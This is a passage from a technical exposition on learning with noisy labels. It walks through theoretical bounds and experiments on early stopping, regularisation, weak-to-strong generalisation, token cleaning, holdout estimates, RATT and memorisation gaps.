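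If the same flip rates apply to every input, the second explanation implies that no input has a noisy positive rate above 0.6, so finding one with a rate of 0.8 would rule it out. But if the flip rates can vary with the input, we can't use other inputs to prove anything about this one.

### Fitting wrong labels

A nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, has a noisy training error of zero. Suppose a new input in the running example has the same true label as its nearest neighbour 97% of the time. The copied label is then wrong with probability 0.218, by the same calculation as for the noisy risk. The table compares this rule with the model from earlier sections that has memorised no wrong labels.

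| Model | Noisy training error | Change when labels are corrected, Rₙ(f) − R̃ₙ(f) | Clean term | Clean risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memorisation | 0.218 | −0.188 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0 | +0.2 | 0.018 | 0.218 |

Minimising the noisy training error multiplied the clean risk by seven. The clean term rose by only 0.018, and most of the increase in clean risk is in the third column. The clean term can even fall when a model memorises, because Rₙ(f) also rises. However, memorisation always raises the upper bound on the clean term by increasing the Rademacher complexity.

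### Early stopping

Early stopping ends training before the noisy training error reaches its minimum. It relies on the assumption that a network learns patterns shared by many examples before it learns individual wrong labels. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, prove this under the following conditions:

- The inputs have length 1 and form K tight clusters of similar size.
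- All the inputs in a cluster have the same true label, which is a number between −1 and 1.
- In every cluster, the share of wrong labels is at most one eighth of the smallest gap between the label values of two classes.
- The network has a single, sufficiently wide hidden layer with a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU. Gradient descent on the squared loss adjusts only the weights of that layer.

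With high probability over the initial weights, after O(K) steps the network gives the true label to every input near a cluster centre. This includes the training examples with wrong labels, whatever pattern those labels follow within a cluster.

With labels of −1 and 1, the gap is 2, so the theorem allows up to 25% wrong labels in each cluster. The running example satisfies this if the clusters are large. With 50 examples per cluster, random flips at 20% would put almost one cluster in five over the limit. The limit is much stricter with more classes. For ten evenly spaced label values, the gap is 2/9 and the limit is 2.8%.

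The proof uses the fact that similar inputs have similar gradients. Suppose a cluster contains 80 labels of 1 and 20 of −1. A gradient step moves all 100 outputs together towards the average label of 0.6, which is closer to 1 than to −1. Fitting the 20 wrong labels requires moving their outputs separately, in directions where the gradient is weak. Li and colleagues measured the singular values of the matrix of derivatives for a network with about 270,000 weights on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars. Only 10 to 20 of them exceeded a tenth of the largest. Under the squared loss, the speed of learning in a direction is proportional to the square of its singular value, so learning in all the remaining directions is at least 100 times slower than in the fastest.

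The MNIST experiment trained a four-layer network with 4.8 million weights on 50,000 handwritten digits, with up to half of the labels replaced by random ones. After 200 epochs the network fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly and did badly on test images. When training stopped after a few iterations, the network's predictions on the training images matched the true labels nearly 100% of the time, even at the highest level of corruption. About 45% of the labels are wrong at that level, far more than the theorem allows for ten classes, so the theorem's limit is much stricter than it needs to be for this data set.

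### Two stages of learning

The analysis by Li and colleagues covers networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer convolutional network without that restriction. Each input combines a signal that determines the true label with random noise unrelated to that label. In the first stage of training, the network learns the signal, so it fits every correct label and assigns every wrongly labelled example to its true class. In the second stage, it uses the random noise in the inputs to memorise wrong labels.

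The derivative of the logistic loss helps to explain the change. Suppose 80% of the examples have correct labels with margin m, and the other 20% have wrong labels with margin −m. Increasing m along the signal lowers the correctly labelled examples' contribution to the average loss at a rate of 0.8/(1 + exp(m)), and raises the wrongly labelled examples' contribution at a rate of 0.2/(1 + exp(−m)). These rates are equal at m = ln 4, or about 1.4. Beyond that point, a larger margin would raise the average loss, so the network can lower it further only by treating the wrongly labelled examples differently.

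If training stops at the end of the first stage, the test error is at most exp(−d/(C′n)), where d is the number of features in each part of the input and C′ is a constant. If training continues until the loss is near zero, the test error is at least half the smaller flip rate, which is 10% in the running example. The test inputs in this theorem reuse the random parts of training inputs with fresh noise added, so they contain patterns the network has memorised. Memorisation might increase the error less on ordinary test data.

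The theorem also requires d to be at least of order n². For 50,000 examples that is about 2.5 billion features, whereas a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072. The two stages still appear in practice. Han and colleagues trained a standard image network on two CIFAR-10 classes with 20% of labels flipped, almost the same set-up as the running example. The network's agreement with the wrong labels first fell and then rose to 100%, while its test accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on correct labels. The theory covers only random flips, and Han and colleagues leave input-dependent noise to future work.

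### Stopping by noisy validation error

Nobody can calculate when the first stage ends, so in practice people stop when accuracy on held-out data begins to fall. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, ask whether the held-out labels can be noisy too. For symmetric noise at rate ρ with c classes, they use

R̃(f) = ρ + (1 − cρ/(c − 1))R(f),

which for two classes is the relation from the first section. As long as the factor in brackets is positive, the model with the lowest noisy risk also has the lowest clean risk. They also prove that no other kind of noise guarantees this for every data distribution and every set of models.

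If one of the models is the best possible classifier, a weaker condition is enough. The noise only has to leave the most probable label at each input unchanged, as in the earlier case for ignoring the noise. If 40% of positives were flipped, the example with a 45% noisy positive rate violates this condition, and noisy validation would favour the wrong answer.

These results assume an unlimited validation set. In the running example, a one-percentage-point difference in clean error produces only a 0.6-point difference in noisy error. That is about the standard error of a noisy error rate measured on 5,000 examples, although comparing two models on the same examples makes the difference easier to detect.

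Toner and Storkey tested six loss functions on each of ten noisy data sets. In 93% of these 60 settings, stopping by noisy accuracy did no worse than stopping by clean accuracy, allowing for variation between runs. It beat training without early stopping in 75% of settings. The table gives final clean test accuracy (%) for some of the successes and failures.

| Data, noise and loss | Stopped by noisy accuracy | Stopped by clean accuracy | Not stopped early |
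|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, symmetric, cross-entropy | 88.4 | 88.3 | 34.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, symmetric, cross-entropy | 83.2 | 83.0 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric, cross-entropy | 83.6 | 83.6 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric, loss corrected for the flip rates | 84.6 | 85.4 | 89.6 |
| EMNIST, input-dependent, squared error | 53.9 | 75.1 | 76.3 |

On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, early stopping did harm even with clean validation labels, so noise in the validation set was not the cause. The rule stopped training after ten epochs without improvement, which may have been too soon. The EMNIST row does show noisy validation failing, though the result varied greatly between runs.

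How well the method works also depends on the kind of model. With 42% asymmetric noise, choosing the depth of a decision tree by noisy accuracy gave a clean accuracy 18% below the best available. For a neural network trained on the same data, noisy and clean accuracy peaked at almost the same epoch. Toner and Storkey say their theory does not explain why networks do so well.

### Penalising the distance from initialisation

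Early stopping keeps the weights near their starting point, and Li and colleagues prove that fitting wrong labels would take them far from it. If two inputs of length 1 are a distance r apart and have labels of −1 and 1, the weights must move by at least an amount of order 2/r to fit both. This suggests penalising the distance directly. *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, by Hu, Li and Yu, proposes minimising

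½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − ỹᵢ)² + (β²/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ contains the initial weights, θ the current ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The analysis assumes a network so wide that its output is almost linear in the change of the weights. Training then gives the same result as kernel ridge regression. The kernel k(x, x′) is the inner product of the output's gradients at x and x′, taken with respect to the weights and evaluated at their initial values. It is large when a change of weights that alters the output at x also alters it at x′. Let H be the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of training inputs, and y the vector of clean labels.

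Theorem 5.1 of the paper assumes that each noisy label is the clean label, between −1 and 1, plus an error with mean zero and a typical size of at most σ. The average diagonal entry of H must stay bounded. For any loss between 0 and 1 that is 1-Lipschitz in the prediction and zero for a perfect prediction, with probability at least 1 − δ,

clean risk ≤ ((β + O(1))/2)·√(yᵀH⁻¹y/n) + O(σ/β) + Δₙ.

O(·) hides constants that the theorem does not specify. The terms have the following meanings:

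- **yᵀH⁻¹y** measures how far the weights would have to move to fit the clean labels. Take two inputs with kernel value 1 for each with itself and 0.9 between them. If both labels are 1, the quantity is 1.05. If the labels are 1 and −1, it is 20.
- **σ/β** limits the effect of label noise on the trained model. A stronger penalty reduces it but increases the first term, because the penalty also makes the clean labels harder to fit.
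- **Δₙ** is a sampling term of order √(ln(n/(δβ))/n), plus smaller contributions from σ. It vanishes as the training set grows.

The first term uses the clean labels, so the learner cannot compute it from the noisy data. The guarantee is therefore conditional. If the clean labels are easy for this kernel to fit, training with the penalty gives a low clean risk. When yᵀH⁻¹y stays bounded as n grows, the best β is of order n^(1/4) and the bound falls as 1/n^(1/4), whereas the corresponding bound for clean labels falls as 1/√n, up to logarithms. Halving the bound therefore takes sixteen times as much data with noisy labels, compared with about four times as much with clean ones.

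Label flips do not have mean zero, because the average noisy label is (1 − 2ρ)y. A second theorem handles this by dividing the noise and sampling terms by 1 − 2ρ, the same factor as in the corrected loss. Training doesn't require the value of ρ, since multiplying all the scores by a positive number leaves the predicted classes unchanged.

Hu, Li and Yu also propose adding a trainable number to the output for each training example and discarding these numbers after training. The numbers can offset wrong labels, and in very wide networks the method is equivalent to the distance penalty. Hu, Li and Yu tested this version on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34, a standard image network. With 20%, 40% and 60% of labels wrong, it reached 92.3%, 88.9% and 83.9% accuracy at the end of training with the squared loss, compared with 89.7%, 86.4% and 79.1% for early stopping with cross-entropy. According to the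 paper, ResNet-34 probably falls outside the regime the theory describes, so the theorem does not explain these results.

### Regularising the representation

Another approach is to restrict what the network can learn. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels via Regularization between Representations* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) separates approximation error from estimation error. Approximation error comes from the limits of the model class, and estimation error is the gap between the trained model and the best one in the class. A larger class has a lower approximation error but usually a higher estimation error.

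Symmetric noise shifts this balance towards smaller models. The bound for two classes divides the estimation error by 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the flip rate, and leaves the approximation error unchanged. Suppose that on clean data a large model has an estimation error one point higher than a small model's and an approximation error two points lower, so its total error is one point lower. At a flip rate of 25%, the difference in estimation error doubles to two points and the models tie. Above that rate, the small model is better.

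The bound is useful only for this qualitative comparison. For a class with a VC dimension of 100, about that of a linear classifier with 100 features, the limit on the estimation error in the running example is 2.3. That limit is vacuous, so the theorem compares two upper limits that may both be far above the true errors.

One way to shrink the model class is to freeze a pretrained encoder and train only a linear classifier on top. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, freezing helped at high symmetric noise rates but hurt at low ones. It also hurt when the noise was asymmetric or depended on the image. Such noise adds a bias to the estimation error, and the size of the model class does not control that bias. The frozen DINOv2 features discussed earlier did much better on human label errors, probably because a stronger encoder leaves less approximation error.

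The regulariser lets the encoder learn, but penalises the network when distances between its outputs don't match distances between features learned without labels. If two photographs have similar label-free features, giving them different classes increases the penalty. This assumes that inputs with similar features have the same true label.

On CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, the regulariser raised accuracy at the end of training from 15.1% to 56.8%. With 40% asymmetric noise, it raised accuracy only from 56.6% to 58.5%. On CIFAR-10N Worst, the noisiest set of human labels, it raised accuracy from 77.7% to 88.7%.

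### When a student beats its own labels

Labels often come from another model or from simple rules, and when these mislabel an input, they give it the same wrong label every time. For two classes with 20% of labels wrong in this way, the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues implies that no method can guarantee an error below 10% without a further assumption. Yet a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels often becomes more accurate than those labels, which is called weak-to-strong generalisation.

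*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) illustrates this with film reviews. A rule labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and ignores all other reviews. If the rule is wrong on a share α of the reviews it labels, an earlier bound limits the student's error on them to 4α(1 − α), which is 64% when α = 20%. This bound exceeds α whenever α is below 75%, so it can't show that the student corrects any of the rule's mistakes. It also counts every unlabelled review as an error, although guessing would get half of them right.

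Their own bound assumes that the student usually gives the same answer to neighbouring inputs, such as paraphrases of a review. It also assumes that correctly and incorrectly labelled reviews are often neighbours. The expansion constant c measures this: any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled reviews that the student gets right must have neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones, and their share of that group must be more than c times the set's share of its own. Right answers then carry over to the mislabelled reviews. For reviews of one true class,

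student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3c/2) + (2α/(1 − 2α))·u,

where u is the share of reviews on which the student's answer changes between neighbours. With c = 0 and u = 0, this is the crude allowance from the three-term bound.

If the student corrects every wrong label and changes nothing else, it disagrees with the labels at rate α. With u = 0, the bound is then α(2 − 3c/2), which is below α only if c exceeds 2/3. Even at c = 1, the bound is α/2, although the student's true error is zero. Lang and colleagues estimated c for a linear classifier on pretrained text features and calculated a sharper version of the bound.

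| True class of review | Wrong labels | Estimated c | Student's disagreement with labels | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the wrong labels on negative reviews. On positive reviews, the expansion was too weak, and the student did slightly worse than the rule. The estimate of c comes from a search that may miss the worst case. Estimating c also requires true labels, so a learner with only the rule's labels cannot check the assumption. The result also depends on the choice of student, because a classifier that only counts words can reproduce the rule exactly and correct none of its errors.

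### Misfit and inherited errors

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove a different kind of bound:

student's risk ≤ teacher's risk − misfit + ε.

The misfit is the average discrepancy between the student's predictions and the teacher's. For the squared loss, if the teacher's risk is 0.10, the misfit is 0.04 and ε is zero, the student's risk is at most 0.06. Earlier bounds of this form required a convex class of students and left ε largely unspecified. The new bound does not require convexity and gives a formula for ε.

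A large misfit alone is not evidence of improvement, because a student can also disagree with a teacher that is right. The term ε accounts for this. It is zero when the student's predictions equal the average predictions, over the randomness of training, of all the teachers that could have produced that student. Xu and colleagues show that in a ridge regression example, ε tends to zero as the student grows. But in general nobody can compute that average, and the formula also contains the student's unknown distance from the truth.

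*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that, for linear learners and the squared loss, a student inherits only the parts of the teacher's error that pass through its own learning rule. The paper describes two cases in which the teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the largest component of the teachers' error.

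They also prove that unlabelled data may not be enough to tell which case applies. In their example, two possible truths are consistent with the same inputs, teachers and trained students. Training on the first teacher's labels raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 under one truth and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 under the other. Without clean labels, any procedure for deciding whether training helps must be wrong at least half the time under one of the two truths. This is the same difficulty as with the 45% noisy positive rate, except that the unknown is the teacher's error instead of the flip rate.

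A few clean labels can be enough to choose how to weight m teachers, because the learner has to estimate at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however many features the student uses. This result depends on linearity, and Li and Cai note that it no longer holds when a nonlinear network is fine-tuned.

### Selecting tokens for fine-tuning

Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, apply the idea of noisy labels to language models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict each token, or piece of text, in a set of example responses. It treats every response token as worth learning, although many are stock phrases that the model already knows. Pang and colleagues regard "worth learning" as a label that is wrong for such tokens. If η is the share of tokens with a wrong label and M is the number of tokens, their bound on the error after training on all of them is

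η + √(2 ln(4/δ)/M).

They call the two terms data quality and data quantity. The first resembles the allowance α and does not shrink with more data. The second corresponds to the sampling part of the clean term. This second term treats tokens as independent, although neighbouring words are not, and it does not account for the complexity of the model class, although training picks the model using these same tokens.

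Removing tokens improves the bound if it lowers η by more than it raises the second term. If cleaning keeps a share r of the tokens and lowers the noise rate to η̂, the condition is

η − η̂ ≥ √(2 ln(4/δ)/M)·(1/√r − 1).

With ten million tokens, r = 0.6 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0003. Discarding 40% of the tokens would be worthwhile if it lowered the noise rate by just 0.03 percentage points. For large data sets, almost any reduction in the noise rate satisfies the condition.

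The method scores each token by how much lower its loss is under a better reference model than under a base model, then keeps the highest-scoring 60%. The reference can stay fixed, or training can update it after each batch of cleaned data. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks.

| Training tokens | LLaMA-3.2-3B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.9 | 56.7 | 54.1 |
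| Random 60% | 49.4 | 56.6 | 53.6 |
| Cleaned with a fixed reference | 52.0 | 58.9 | 55.2 |
| Cleaned with an updated reference | 53.0 | 59.2 | 55.0 |

Cleaning relies on the reference model being better than the base model at the task. Where it is worse, its scores can raise the noise rate, and each update then makes the next round of cleaning less reliable. With the updated reference, the smallest model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 45.5 to 51.1 over four rounds, but its score on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, fell in every round, from 57.3 to 56.2. Using a stronger reference, an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 68.2 on MMLU, did not solve the problem. The small model scored 57.0 on MMLU after training on the data it cleaned, about the same as with the original reference. Pang and colleagues suggest that the larger model may be no better on the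 kinds of text in the training data.

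## Estimating the clean risk with held-out or randomly labelled data

A learner that cannot minimise the clean risk can still measure it. The direct way is to set aside some examples, have experts check their labels, and count the trained model's mistakes on them. Because training never used these examples, Hoeffding's inequality applies as it does to a classifier chosen in advance. With m checked examples and probability at least 1 − δ,

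R(f) ≤ error on the holdout + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

At δ = 0.05, the holdout margin is 0.039 with 1,000 examples and 0.012 with 10,000. If the running example's model gets 3% of the held-out examples wrong, its clean risk is at most 0.069 with 1,000 examples and 0.042 with 10,000. The best bound calculated earlier from the noisy training set was 0.78. The holdout margin does not depend on the noise in the training labels, the size of the network or its Lipschitz constant.

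Hoeffding's inequality is also pessimistic for accurate models, because it allows for as much sampling variation as an error rate near 50% would produce. For 30 mistakes in 1,000 examples, an exact binomial calculation lowers the upper limit on the error rate from 0.069 to about 0.04.

### Reusing the holdout

The guarantee covers one model. Someone who tests k models and keeps the best needs a union bound, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(k/δ). For 100 models and 1,000 examples, the margin grows from 0.039 to 0.062.

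Even this guarantee requires all 100 models to be fixed before anyone sees a holdout result. If a developer instead adjusts each model according to whether the last change improved the holdout result, a hundred yes-or-no answers can lead to about 2¹⁰⁰ different models. A union bound over all of them gives a margin of 0.19, or 0.06 with 10,000 examples. These margins cover the worst case, and *RATT* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that this kind of overfitting is surprisingly absent on large benchmarks.

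A holdout also takes labelled examples away from training. Cross-validation avoids this by rotating the held-out part, but with k parts it needs about k times as much computation. Wainwright (2025) points out in *Wild refitting for black box prediction* that cross-validation also estimates the average risk over possible training sets, not the risk of the particular model someone is about to use.

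### Wrong labels in the test set

The "clean" labels may be wrong too. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors in ten standard test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers examined each flagged example, or a random sample of them for the two largest data sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong.

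| Data set | Content | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |

These are lower limits, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm passed.

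If a share ε of the holdout labels is wrong, the measured error can differ from the error on correct labels by as much as ε in either direction. For example, if a two-class model has a 3% error and 3.3% of the holdout labels are wrong, the measured error is 6.1% when the model's mistakes are independent of the annotators'. If the model makes all its mistakes on examples that the annotators also got wrong, it agrees with those wrong labels and the measured error is only 0.3%. A safe bound therefore adds ε to the margin, and a larger holdout does not reduce ε.

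Agreement of this kind is a practical problem when comparing models. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced systematic label errors more often than smaller ones. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but increasing the share of originally mislabelled test images did. A 6% rise on ImageNet was enough for ResNet-18 to beat the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels, and a 5% rise on CIFAR-10 was enough for VGG-11 to beat VGG-19. Symmetric noise would have preserved the ranking, given enough test data, but human labelling errors are rarely symmetric.

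### Adding examples with random labels

RATT, short for Randomly Assign, Train and Track, needs no labelled holdout. It labels m unlabelled examples by fair coin tosses, adds them to the n original examples, and trains on the combined set. A model that fits the original labels but not the random ones has learned something that carries over to new data.

Let E_orig be the model's error on the original examples and E_rand its error on the random labels. For two classes and a classifier that minimises the 0–1 training error, Garg and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

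R(f) ≤ E_orig + 1 − 2E_rand + (√2·E_rand + 2 + m/(2n))·√(ln(4/δ)/m).

This assumes that the original labels are clean and that m is smaller than n.

Suppose n = 40,000, m = 8,000 and δ = 0.05. A model with an error of 0.02 on the original data and 0.48 on the random labels has a bound of 0.02 + 1 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.06 before the sampling term is added. The sampling term is 0.065, so the full bound is 0.125. A model that memorises everything has zero error on both, so its bound is 1 before the sampling term is added and 1.05 after, which is vacuous even if the model does well on new data.

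Every percentage point by which the model beats chance on the random labels adds two points to the bound, so training should stop before the model memorises those labels. This is feasible because networks tend to learn true labels first.

#### Why the bound holds

With two classes, a classifier that disagrees with a wrong label has predicted the true one. On fresh examples with wrong labels, a classifier f with clean risk R(f) therefore has error 1 − R(f), measured against those labels. Training pulls f towards the wrong labels in the training set, so its error on those, E_wrong, should be no higher than on fresh ones. Apart from sampling error, this gives R(f) ≤ 1 − E_wrong.

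To prove that training has this effect, Garg and colleagues compare the trained classifier f with a classifier f*. This is the one that would have the lowest error if the training set contained the whole population of wrongly labelled examples in place of the sample. On the actual training set, f does at least as well as f*. On the imagined one, f* does at least as well as f. The correctly labelled examples are the same in both, so adding the two inequalities cancels their contribution and leaves

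E_wrong(f) − (1 − R(f)) ≤ E_wrong(f*) − (1 − R(f*)).

The choice of f* does not depend on which wrongly labelled examples the sample contains, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the right-hand side.

E_wrong can be estimated without identifying which random labels are wrong. About half of the random labels are right by chance, so E_rand is roughly the average of the error rates on the right and wrong halves. The right half comes from the same distribution as the original examples, and training treats the two alike, so the error on it is close to E_orig. Hence E_wrong ≈ 2E_rand − E_orig, and substituting this into R(f) ≤ 1 − E_wrong gives the bound. In the worked case, the estimate of E_wrong is 0.96 − 0.02 = 0.94.

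The quantity 1 − 2E_rand resembles the Rademacher complexity, but it uses the fit from one training run instead of the best fit in the whole class. Garg and colleagues prove that it exceeds the complexity by at most a sampling term. It can be far lower than the complexity for a network that could memorise random labels but has not yet done so.

#### The price of the random labels

The bound applies to the model trained on the mixture. In the worked case, about 4,000 of the 48,000 training labels are wrong, which may make that model worse than one trained on the original data alone. Raising m to 40,000 would roughly halve the sampling term to 0.033, but a quarter of the training labels would then be wrong.

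A holdout of 8,000 correct labels would have a margin of error of only 0.014. RATT therefore makes sense when unlabelled examples are plentiful and every correct label is needed for training.

With K classes, the term 1 − 2E_rand becomes (K − 1) − K·E_rand, so with ten classes, each percentage point by which memorisation lowers E_rand adds ten points to the bound. The sampling term also grows, to about 0.38 for the same sample sizes.

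### The assumption for deep networks

The theorem requires a classifier that minimises the 0–1 training error. A deep network that can memorise every label reaches that minimum only when it has memorised them all. A useful bound requires stopping training earlier, but the theorem then no longer applies. Garg and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models trained by gradient descent on the squared loss. This result holds if removing one training example changes the expected error by at most β/n. Its bound has an additional term, √((4/δ)(1/m + 3β/(m + n))), which is 0.12 with β = 1 and the sample sizes above.

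For deep networks, they cannot prove that the error on wrongly labelled training examples is no higher than on fresh ones, apart from a term of order 1/√m, so they assume it. This is easy to accept late in training, because a network that has memorised its labels has E_wrong = 0, but the bound is vacuous at that point. The assumption is needed earlier, when the network has fitted few of the random labels. The argument for it at that stage is that deep networks behave much like linear models early in training. A user of the bound can't check the assumption directly, because that would require knowing the clean risk.

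The experiments in *RATT* gave useful bounds on two-class problems. For BERT, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews, the bound implied an accuracy of at least 79.8%, and the true accuracy was 88.04%. For the ten-class problems, MNIST and CIFAR-10, the predicted accuracies in the paper's table omit a sampling term of 30.7 percentage points, so they are estimates, not guarantees. On CIFAR-100, the bound was vacuous.

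### When the original labels are noisy

If the original labels come from the noisy distribution, the argument still works, but R(f) becomes the noisy risk R̃(f). The model may then look bad because it disagrees with wrong labels, or look good because it has learned a systematic mistake.

In the running example, suppose we add 10,000 randomly labelled examples to the 50,000 original ones and the model still memorises nothing. Then E_orig is 0.218, E_rand is 0.5 and the sampling term is 0.059, so the noisy risk is at most 0.277. If the flips are independent with a known rate of 20%, then by the flip-rate formula the clean risk is at most (0.277 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.13. This bound is much tighter than the earlier ones based on complexity, but it relies on the flip rate and on the assumption about training. A thousand expert-checked labels gave a bound of 0.069 without relying on either.

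### Robustness, rationality and memorisation gaps

Random labels can also show where a generalisation gap comes from. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *For Self-Supervised Learning, Rationality Implies Generalization, Provably*, run the same training procedure twice. One run uses the labels as they are. The other first replaces each label, with probability 5%, by a random class. All accuracies are relative to the labels before this replacement. The difference between training and test accuracy in the ordinary run then splits into three gaps:

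- **Robustness gap:** training accuracy in the ordinary run minus training accuracy in the run with injected noise. It measures how much the noise harms the fit.
- **Memorisation gap:** within the noisy run, accuracy on the whole training set minus accuracy on the examples that received a wrong label. It is large if the model has learned the wrong labels.
- **Rationality gap:** accuracy on those wrongly labelled examples minus test accuracy in the ordinary run. It is positive if seeing an input with a wrong label leads to better predictions than not seeing it at all.

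The three differences add up exactly to the generalisation gap. Counting negative ones as zero turns the equation into an upper bound.

For example, one network trained with SimCLR had a training accuracy of 93.97% on CIFAR-10, which fell to 93.75% with injected noise. Accuracy on the wrongly labelled images was 92.97%, and test accuracy in the ordinary run was 92.00%. The successive gaps are therefore 0.22, 0.78 and 0.97 points, which add up to 1.97.

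SimCLR is a self-supervised method, so it learns features from images without labels. A linear classifier then learns to predict the labels from the frozen features. The table compares SimCLR with two other self-supervised methods, MoCo v2 and AMDIM, on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. All figures are percentage points.

| Features | Generalisation gap | Robustness | Memorisation | Rationality | Sum of gaps |
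|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2, ResNet-18 | 1.43 | 0.15 | 1.24 | 0.03 | 1.43 |
| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | 1.97 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.97 |
| AMDIM, own encoder | 6.68 | 2.08 | 5.69 | 0.00 | 7.77 |
| AMDIM, ResNet-50 | 14.73 | 1.81 | 16.63 | 0.00 | 18.43 |

For all twelve self-supervised models without augmentation, the sum exceeded the true gap by less than four points. Memorisation was usually the largest part of the sum, especially for models that generalised badly.

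Ordinary supervised training gives a very different result. A network that interpolates has 100% training accuracy in the ordinary run. In the noisy run with ten classes, it fits every label, including the roughly 4.5% that are wrong. Measured against the correct labels, its accuracy is therefore 95.5% on the whole training set and 0% on the wrongly labelled examples. The robustness gap is 4.5 points, the memorisation gap is 95.5 and the rationality gap is zero, so the sum is 100 whatever the test accuracy. The Inception network in the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues had a true gap of only about 14 points without augmentation, but this bound would be the same for a network that had learned nothing. Bansal and colleagues also measured three supervised networks on CIFAR-10 and found large memorisation gaps.

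The self-supervised models avoid this because a linear classifier on frozen features cannot fit many wrong labels. When Bansal and colleagues randomised every CIFAR-10 label, SimCLR with a linear classifier fitted only 22% of them.

#### Bounding memorisation

For self-supervised models, Bansal and colleagues prove that the memorisation gap is at most

(1/η)·√(C/(2n)),

where η is the injected noise rate and C measures how much the classifier's mistakes reveal about the injected noise. If they reveal nothing, the classifier must be as accurate on wrongly labelled examples as on the rest. The features do not enter into C, however large the network that produced them, because that network never saw a label.

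C is at most the number of bits needed to describe the linear classifier, but this limit is too large to be useful. With n = 50,000 and η = 0.05, the bound is vacuous once C reaches about 360 bits, and a linear classifier with 512 features and ten classes has 5,120 weights. Bansal and colleagues therefore estimate C by repeating the noisy run 20 times. For the SimCLR network in the table, the resulting limit on the memorisation gap gave a bound of 15.75 points on the generalisation gap. The bound was 70.52 points for AMDIM with its own encoder and vacuous for AMDIM with ResNet-50. On ImageNet, two SimCLR models had bounds of about 47 and 48 points, although their true gaps were below one point.

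#### What the rationality gap hides

The rationality gap contains the test accuracy, so calculating the full sum requires a test set. Without one, the decomposition bounds the clean risk only if we assume the rationality gap is small.

That assumption can fail, for example when the features separate the classes perfectly on the training images but are zero for every other image. A linear classifier on these features would have small robustness and memorisation gaps, but its test accuracy would be no better than chance because of a large rationality gap.

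Sensible methods should have a small rationality gap. If a model predicted better on inputs it had seen with a wrong label than on inputs it had not seen, a user could add each test input to the training set with a random label, retrain, and read off the prediction. Bansal and colleagues prove that this would raise test accuracy by nearly the whole rationality gap. This procedure is far too slow to use, but it shows that a method with a large rationality gap is not making the best use of its data. The gap was below one point for all twelve CIFAR-10 models trained without augmentation. With augmentation it reached 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 on ImageNet, because the augmented training images no longer follow the same distribution as the test images.

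For two classes, RATT's assumption about deep networks is almost the same condition. RATT assumes that the error on wrong labels is no higher in training than on fresh data. Since a model that disagrees with a wrong label must predict the true one, this means that training on wrong labels does not help the model predict the true labels. However, RATT compares both accuracies for the model trained on the mixture, whereas the rationality gap uses the test accuracy of a model trained without the injected noise.

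Any noise in the original labels also affects the decomposition. If 20% of them were wrong before the experiment, "test accuracy" measures agreement with noisy labels.

### Later methods that use random or unlabelled data

Later work has mostly extended these ideas without testing their assumptions. For example, *Why the pseudo label based semi-supervised learning algorithm is effective?* (2022) adopts RATT's assumption for training on a model's own predictions.

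*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran, 2022) deals with training sets that are already noisy. At each stage of training, its method gives random labels to a small batch of inputs, takes one training step on the batch, records how much the loss on it falls, and then undoes the step. The average fall is the model's susceptibility. A network trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels needed 99 steps to memorise a single wrong label, whereas one trained with 50% label noise needed two.

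Among networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, susceptibility correlated at 0.88 with the share of wrong training labels that a network had memorised. Choosing networks with high training accuracy and low susceptibility gave an average test accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 77.9% when the choice was made using the true labels. Susceptibility is therefore useful for selecting a model, but it does not bound the clean risk.

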